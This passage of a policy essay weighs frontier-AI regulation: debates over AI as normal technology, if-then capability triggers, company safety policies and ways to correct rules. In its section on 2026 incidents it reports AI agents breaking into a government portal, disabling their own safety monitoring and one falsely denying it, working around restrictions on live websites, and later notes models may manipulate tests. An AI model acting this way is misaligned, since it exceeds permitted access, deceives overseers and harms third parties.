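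Other opponents predict lost growth and delayed cures. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government opposed state rules for frontier AI because it feared they would chill development. The harm from a delay depends on how quickly people would have put the new model to use. If businesses take years to reorganise around AI, holding back the newest model for a month does little economic harm, because most companies are still learning to use older ones. If AI is about to transform medicine and the economy, a month's delay does much more harm, but then the dangerous abilities are probably close as well. Both opponents and supporters need to assume the same pace of progress when they count benefits as when they count risks.

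Technology companies also warn that states will pass conflicting laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry's campaign for a single federal rulebook, which had already suffered defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut. So far, the states that regulate frontier models have mostly copied one another, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety plans. The warning is more plausible for the many state laws on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI.

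The last common prediction is that developers will fix the problems as they improve their models. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize extinction estimates, make the most developed argument for this.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world slowly. Narayanan writes in his slides on the essay that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Both expect organisations to give AI systems important work only after the systems have proved reliable in less important work. They imagine a robot that is told to get paperclips as quickly as possible and tries to steal them. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work.

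*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, doesn't use slow adoption to dismiss misuse, since criminals can use a new model at once. It argues that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Its example is automated tools that find software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, but defenders use them too and have better access to their own systems.

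So they recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses, paying people to report flaws, and screening DNA orders. They oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, so restrictions might delay dangerous capabilities by only a few months. Governments would then need stricter and stricter controls to keep up, and society would depend on a single defence that one technical breakthrough could defeat.

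A few months can still be valuable. Suppose a new model can find flaws in payment software, banks need nine months to fix them, and a rival will publish an equally good model in three months. If the developer releases its model immediately, criminals have nine months to attack. If the developer gives it only to the banks for the first three months, criminals have six. If government help has already cut the repair time to three months, criminals have three months after an immediate release, and none if the banks also get the model three months early. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument, since they think well-run tests before release could give defenders more time.

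They judge how "extraordinary" a restriction is by three features: it responds to harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these features a restriction has, the stronger its justification should be. The third feature is one reason to prefer legislation to the present arrangement, in which the Trump administration runs something like an approval system without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising that system.

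The second feature matters when criminals misuse a model that its developer sold for ordinary purposes. It doesn't apply when a company's own agent breaks into someone else's computer, because the company is responsible for that harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that part should be easier for Narayanan and Kapoor to accept.

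The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start improving itself within about 2 to 10 years, published a detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy prediction tools, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that 40% of US adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project considers hours a poor measure, since an official could get a bad policy from a chatbot in a few minutes. It is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies can use a new model for research the day it is ready.

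The sharpest dispute is over the word "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor use it for a risk that may turn out to be exactly zero, where more research could settle the question. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They compare speculative risks to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Its path was already fixed, so the true chance was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements showed which. They say nuclear war is different because no observation now could show whether it will happen.

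The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction doesn't hold up. Forecasters of nuclear war also lack facts that might be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, and they disagree widely. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also thinks that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. In early March 2020, some people argued that a global pandemic was unlikely because most things stay the same most of the time, while others extended the growth curve and correctly predicted one.

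That example needs caution, because the US government also prepared for a swine flu epidemic in 1976 that never came. The asteroid better supports the AI Futures Project's argument. Astronomers gave it a 2% chance of a collision and kept measuring until they could rule one out, rather than setting the risk aside as speculative. Had they been unable to rule it out, they would have needed to plan for it. If research might show that a risk is zero, governments should pay for the research, but until then the risk has the probability that the evidence supports. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on risks, and the AI Futures Project admits it is inferring that they want speculative risks to get less attention.

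The two sides also agree on several policies. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection however AI develops, and SB 53 contains all three. They doubt that compromise is possible on open models. Releasing such models spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could be disastrous if somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

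Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the US government as bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies is easier, even where it would be less effective. A comparison of the two policies should therefore assume the level of resilience that governments are likely to achieve.

### What happened to the risks called speculative in 2024?

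In August 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons, as quoted by Casper and colleagues. Transformer, which took the risks seriously, agreed that AI had not yet helped amateurs design biological weapons or carried out a catastrophic cyberattack. Two years later, the evidence on these risks is mixed.

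| Risk in the 2024 debate | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI helps novices make biological weapons | Models beat most virologists on a written test, but the main laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices; no AI-assisted mass attack is publicly known |
| AI carries out damaging cyberattacks | Agents have broken into outside systems; none is known to have caused mass casualties |
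| Models act outside their developers' control | This has happened repeatedly, mostly with minor effects |
| Models undermine the people overseeing them | OpenAI has reported agents that weakened its monitoring |
| People permanently lose control of AI | This has not happened |

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of its agents broke into an Australian government portal that held health insurance data. Information Age reported that the government did not learn of the break-in until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

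Four days after Fortune's count, OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic reported similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia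 police, whose system marked it as spam. This case slightly supports Newsom's warning about small models.

These cases are evidence against part of the normal technology view. Agents reached government websites, and the affected governments sometimes learned of it months later, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to discover such behaviour before a system could do anything important. Other parts of their prediction held up. The companies found the behaviour, published it and changed their procedures, and Narayanan and Kapoor had always described deception as an engineering problem that developers would have to keep working on.

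Supporters of regulation now cite these events as well as forecasts. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs on models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, called such agents "harbingers" of a larger threat. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also wrote that AI was advancing far faster than people had first assumed. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House dismissed concerns about national security risks for months until Anthropic announced Mythos.

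Some supporters infer too much from the incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts made it clear that advanced AI poses catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks. Breaking into a website shows that an agent can ignore a restriction, but not that it could resist being shut down or that it wanted to. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because companies ran far more agents in 2026 than in 2024 and disclosed more about them. Still, anyone who thought in 2024 that agents were very unlikely to break out of their tests should now give more weight to the warnings of people who expected it.

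The incidents also exposed a gap in the laws. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Australian break-in would probably meet neither test. The drafters correctly predicted that models would evade control, but they expected the first cases worth reporting to be much more harmful. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for such events and that the EU's reporting duty also has important limits. It discusses the Australian case, an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and another involving the software package service RubyGems.

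Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests. If they are right, the Act regulates the products that its drafters expected to be dangerous but not some of the internal tests in which agents first escaped.

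### Predictions that have not come true

Some predictions of harm have failed, and others can't be judged yet. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor cited the writer Derek Thompson's observation that US unemployment was still below 5%, and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so it's too early to say he was wrong.

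Predictions of damage from regulation are harder to check. Critics of SB 1047 expected AI companies to leave California. Since SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco and kept releasing stronger models, but this is weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have been much more demanding. Any start-ups that were never founded because of SB 53 would not appear in statistics, though the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

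Regulation has some visible downsides. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU an AI model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation, though its complaint was mainly about data protection law. Narayanan and Kapoor give the older example of encryption software, whose export the US government restricted because it feared that criminals would hide their messages. The government later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The prediction was partly right, since criminals do use encryption, but it left out most of the benefits.

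The restrictions on encryption lasted for years after people had good reason to doubt them. A rule for frontier AI could do the same, so its supporters should name the evidence that would lead them to loosen it. Its opponents should name the evidence that would lead them to accept it, as Ball did when he promised to change his position if models learned to reason.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

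In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, Lofgren also complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophes.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS), Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw people's attention away from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, reported its present harms, or emphasised its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but remained just as worried about present harms. In all the groups, present harms concerned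 participants much more than extinction did.

The experiments are good evidence that the public can worry about both at once. They don't show how politicians divide their time, which is what Lofgren complained about. A legislature may pass only one AI bill in a session, and its members have to choose what goes into it.

There are some signs that lawmakers can combine the two. The Great American AI Act, the draft behind the FRONTIER Act, also included disclosure rules for mass layoffs caused by AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The groups that wrote to the Senate about existential risk also wanted protections for children who use chatbots. But the draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, with only the part on frontier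 models, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The layoff rules were left for another bill.

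## Can a rule be tied to a capability without guessing when it will arrive?

Legislators who may get only one AI bill through in a session can pass a conditional rule, whose duties begin only when someone observes a stated capability, instead of choosing between immediate limits and none. A member who expects the capability next year and one who thinks it will never arrive can both vote for the rule, because the doubter thinks its duties will never begin.

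*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) states the idea in general terms. If a model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model until they are. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. People who wanted stronger evidence before regulation proposed something similar. Transformer pointed out that their "blueprint" would have matched possible conditions, such as a specific capability, to policy responses.

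### The six steps

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. His proposal amounts to six steps:

1. Name the capability. Here it is the ability to advise an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. Choose a measurement. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which people try to make the weapon with and without the model. Researchers can use harmless organisms instead, or compare the model's answers with an expert's.
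3. Set the threshold. Karnofsky suggests a chance of success above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
4. Attach duties. The developer may release the model only in ways that stop determined users from getting this advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that can't do this may not release the model or even keep it.
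5. Appoint someone to check. This could be the company's board at first, then outside auditors and eventually a regulator.
6. Prepare the duties early. A developer estimates when its models will reach the threshold and hires enough people to have the protections ready by then.

A rule can be tied to a capability without guessing a date, but it still needs an estimate of how fast the capability is improving, and that speed can change without notice. Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and needs a year to build the protections. A model might pass the warning score just after one test, so the protections could arrive 18 months later. If the dangerous ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, it will grow 32-fold in that period, and the warning score would have to be no higher than 1/32 of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of nine months, a quarter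 would be low enough.

The test must also be accurate. In the payments example, acting at once was worth $1 billion. Suppose the legislature passes the rule now, but its duties begin only if a test detects the dangerous capability, and testing costs $100 million. With a perfect test and protections that are ready in time, the conditional rule is worth $1.4 billion, because developers pay the $1 billion cost only if the capability arrives. If the test misses the capability half the time, and a miss leaves the banks unprotected, the rule is worth only $650 million. The conditional rule is better than acting at once only if the test detects the capability more than about 73% of the time. False alarms matter less in this case. If the test gave a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the capability was absent, the expected cost would be $100 million.

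Karnofsky accepts that conditional rules don't suit every harm. They work best against a few large, preventable disasters. Harms that build up through many small events may be easier to notice and respond to as they happen. One example would be novelists gradually losing sales to AI-written books, since no single capability marks the start of that loss.

### Promises that changed

By September 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published frameworks of this kind. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk, and said it would release only models that rated medium or lower with protections in place. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but left the protections for each level to be chosen case by case. Anthropic made an especially clear promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed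 the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It told reporters that competition had increased and that AI lacked effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if careful developers paused and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, or when all its leading rivals have strong protections and its own are weaker.

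OpenAI had given itself similar freedom when it revised its framework in April 2025. The revision allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The policy change was predictable, since Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary promises wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large profits, and had suggested escape clauses for cases where a less careful rival was about to overtake. But a promise with such a clause gives the public little protection in a race, when people would need it most. A law that binds every developer in a country removes part of the problem, but not the part that comes from foreign rivals.

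Anthropic replaced its hard commitments with public goals and reports on its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological safeguards. That is real progress, but Anthropic had chosen a goal it thought it could probably reach, so meeting it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to give up a product.

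On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is some evidence that a company may pause without having promised to, but it can also end such a pause whenever it likes. Dario Amodei's essay announcing the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes principles for legislation.

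### How the triggers fail

Tests often fall behind the abilities they measure. Anthropic (2026) explained when it rewrote its policy that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the matter, but by the time researchers finished one, more powerful models were available. Tests of AI research ability fell behind too. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests.

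Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a precise trigger. A company reaches it if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, a gain of 81 times.

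Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, when it decided that a large AI speed-up of research would not count if other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2, which is close enough for small choices about method to decide whether the threshold was crossed. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it was not.

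On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones. A week earlier it had admitted that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Counting expected progress lets the company act sooner, but it makes the trigger depend on a forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't include the models' names or expected arrival dates, so outsiders can't check that forecast.

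Companies can also move a threshold when they reach it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a developer to change its threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's November declaration is a counterexample, although it didn't commit the company to a pause. Some of Anthropic's earlier changes look more like what thezvi describes. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it changed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

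Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and people who learn more about a risk should revise their rules. But a company that benefits from a looser threshold is a poor judge of whether to loosen it. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to justify any material change within 30 days, though they can still make the change.

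Some rules avoid difficult tests by using a proxy, such as the computing power or money spent on training. SB 1047's proxies included a training cost above $100 million, which made sense when California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Winter and Bullock observe that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is large enough that a rule based on cost alone would have missed R1. A proxy is still useful for deciding which models to test if someone can change it.

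Self-assessment is another weakness. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Most public information about these risks still comes from the companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic chose to invite METR's review, but it has to get an outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and its public report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Checks on the protections matter as much as checks on the models. According to ai.rud.is, a gap in Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests went unnoticed for eleven months.

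A duty is also of little use if nobody can carry it out in time. In 2023 Anthropic defined the next level of protections in detail and prepared for it, so it could apply them in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It left the later levels largely undefined and hoped to fill them in once it knew more. By 2026 it thought it might be unable to meet them alone. They included a security standard meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, and the RAND Corporation described meeting that standard as "currently not possible". The protections for which Anthropic had done the sixth step worked, but it abandoned its promise to meet the later levels, for which it hadn't done that step.

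### Radical Optionality

A government can fail at the sixth step too. In *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid strict limits on AI for now and spend heavily on being ready to impose them. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
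2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity to provide it, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The strategy therefore still contains a forecast, as they admit, but a much weaker one than a rule against a specific danger would need. The case for the strategy depends mostly on the fourth assumption, because if officials could hire experts and set up secure testing within a month, they would lose little by waiting.

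Winter and Bullock want governments to require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, evaluate models, set security standards, share information with allies and pay enough to hire leading experts. They also want regulators to be able to update definitions, and they suggest if-then commitments as one kind of flexible rule. Whistleblower protection matters because a dangerous act may be legal. They think a company could probably have released a model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos without warning anyone or breaking any law.

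Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to laws that would block regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban's supporters feared a patchwork of burdensome state rules, a problem Winter and Bullock call almost purely hypothetical. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the ban quickly if that forecast had proved wrong.

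The claim that these measures hardly burden innovation is convincing for simple reporting. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to report to the Commerce Department every few months, and the companies that commented didn't object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock compare the burden to sending an email, but someone has to run the tests that the email describes. To assess Anthropic alone, METR needed about 11 weeks of access to the company's data, as well as interviews with its staff. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are heavier than reports, and that badly designed duties could expose trade secrets or become onerous. Large companies can also absorb costs that would hurt a start-up, so the claim depends on exempting small developers.

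The hiring plan would take experts away from other work, perhaps safety research at companies, and few people can evaluate frontier models. The prospect of later rules may also discourage investors, as the possibility of wider liability apparently reduced patenting on medical implants. These drawbacks are probably small compared with those of a licensing system.

Their argument about spending is weaker. They write that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on such an important transition would justify the cost a thousand times over. But the size of the impact matters as much as its probability. A $10 billion programme with a 5% chance of working breaks even only if success is worth $200 billion, so it would not be worthwhile if all it could do was prevent one $100 billion shutdown of the payments network. For the programme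 to pay for itself a thousand times over, success would have to be worth $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

Winter and Bullock also treat a failed policy as mere waste, although it can do harm. If a measure has a 5% chance of some benefit and a 10% chance of doing half as much damage, its expected value is zero before anyone pays for it. They do warn against counterproductive measures, and they intend their argument only for measures likely to help. Within that limit, the argument supports generous budgets for testing and staff, which are cheap compared with the possible losses. But a government can't use it to decide which of two measures to fund first, and there are too few skilled people to do everything.

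### Four ways to correct a rule

Lawmakers who can't be sure they chose the right trigger can write ways to correct it into the rule. Each of the usual methods works best for one kind of mistake.

| Method | Mistake it corrects | Enacted example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Acting too early | Surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 |
| Scheduled review | Aiming at the wrong thing, if lawmakers act on the findings | Annual review of definitions under SB 53 |
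| Delegated power to update | Aiming at the wrong thing | Computing threshold in the EU AI Act |
| Reporting duty | Acting too late | Reports on internal models under SB 53 |

A sunset clause forces a rule's supporters to win another vote. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers and set 16 of the provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and the other two lapsed in 2020. So a sunset clause removes few rules that have powerful defenders. It can also end a good rule by accident. For example, a safety rule for frontier AI might expire during a deadlock in Congress, just as the danger it addressed became real. Sunsets are therefore better suited to burdensome restrictions than to reporting duties, because the reports would help Congress decide whether to renew those restrictions.

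SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the state should change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. These reviews can help officials spot an outdated proxy for capability, but the legislature has to pass another bill to replace it. The EU's method is faster because the European Commission can itself change the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

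The Commission can update only what the Act lets it update. Winter and Bullock note that the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and that the Commission can't change this. As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has made a new one with its own legal duties. Lawmakers should therefore let regulators decide the details most likely to go out of date, which may include the type of thing they regulate. In the United States, recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much of this authority Congress can delegate.

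Reporting duties apply before anyone knows whether a rule is necessary. SB 53 makes large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones, normally every three months. The state still depends on the companies to assess the risk competently, so it needs experts who can question the results.

### Too late, or too ready

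People who fear the most severe risks object that a trigger may come too late. A capability might appear suddenly between two tests, or a user might draw it out of a released model with better prompts or further training. If the developer has published the weights, no later duty can undo the release. The model may also hide what it can do. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A trigger that relies on test scores could then fail precisely when a model works against the people overseeing it. Karnofsky concedes that his framework probably can't be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

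A rule can partly avoid this guess by changing what triggers its duties. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has called for a positive case that a model is far from a threshold, instead of waiting for a fixed test to show that the model has crossed it. Legislators could do the same and start the duties when a developer can no longer rule the capability out. That would catch more hidden capabilities but also cause more false alarms, so it suits inexpensive or reversible duties, such as stronger security, better than a ban. This approach doesn't help if the evidence is false, which is a reason to let outsiders examine a model's training and internal workings as well as its answers.

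The opposite objection is that officials with standing powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this risk, but argue that information-gathering is hard to abuse and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They left broad emergency powers out of their proposals because of events like the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation.

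If a regulator can collect evidence but can't act on it, Congress has to pass a law after the warning arrives, while models keep improving. A conditional rule avoids this delay because lawmakers agree on the duties in advance, but someone must have the power to declare that those duties have begun. Legislators can make that power harder to misuse by writing the trigger into the law, requiring the regulator to publish its evidence where that is safe, letting companies appeal to a court, and ending each order after a few months unless the regulator proves its case again.
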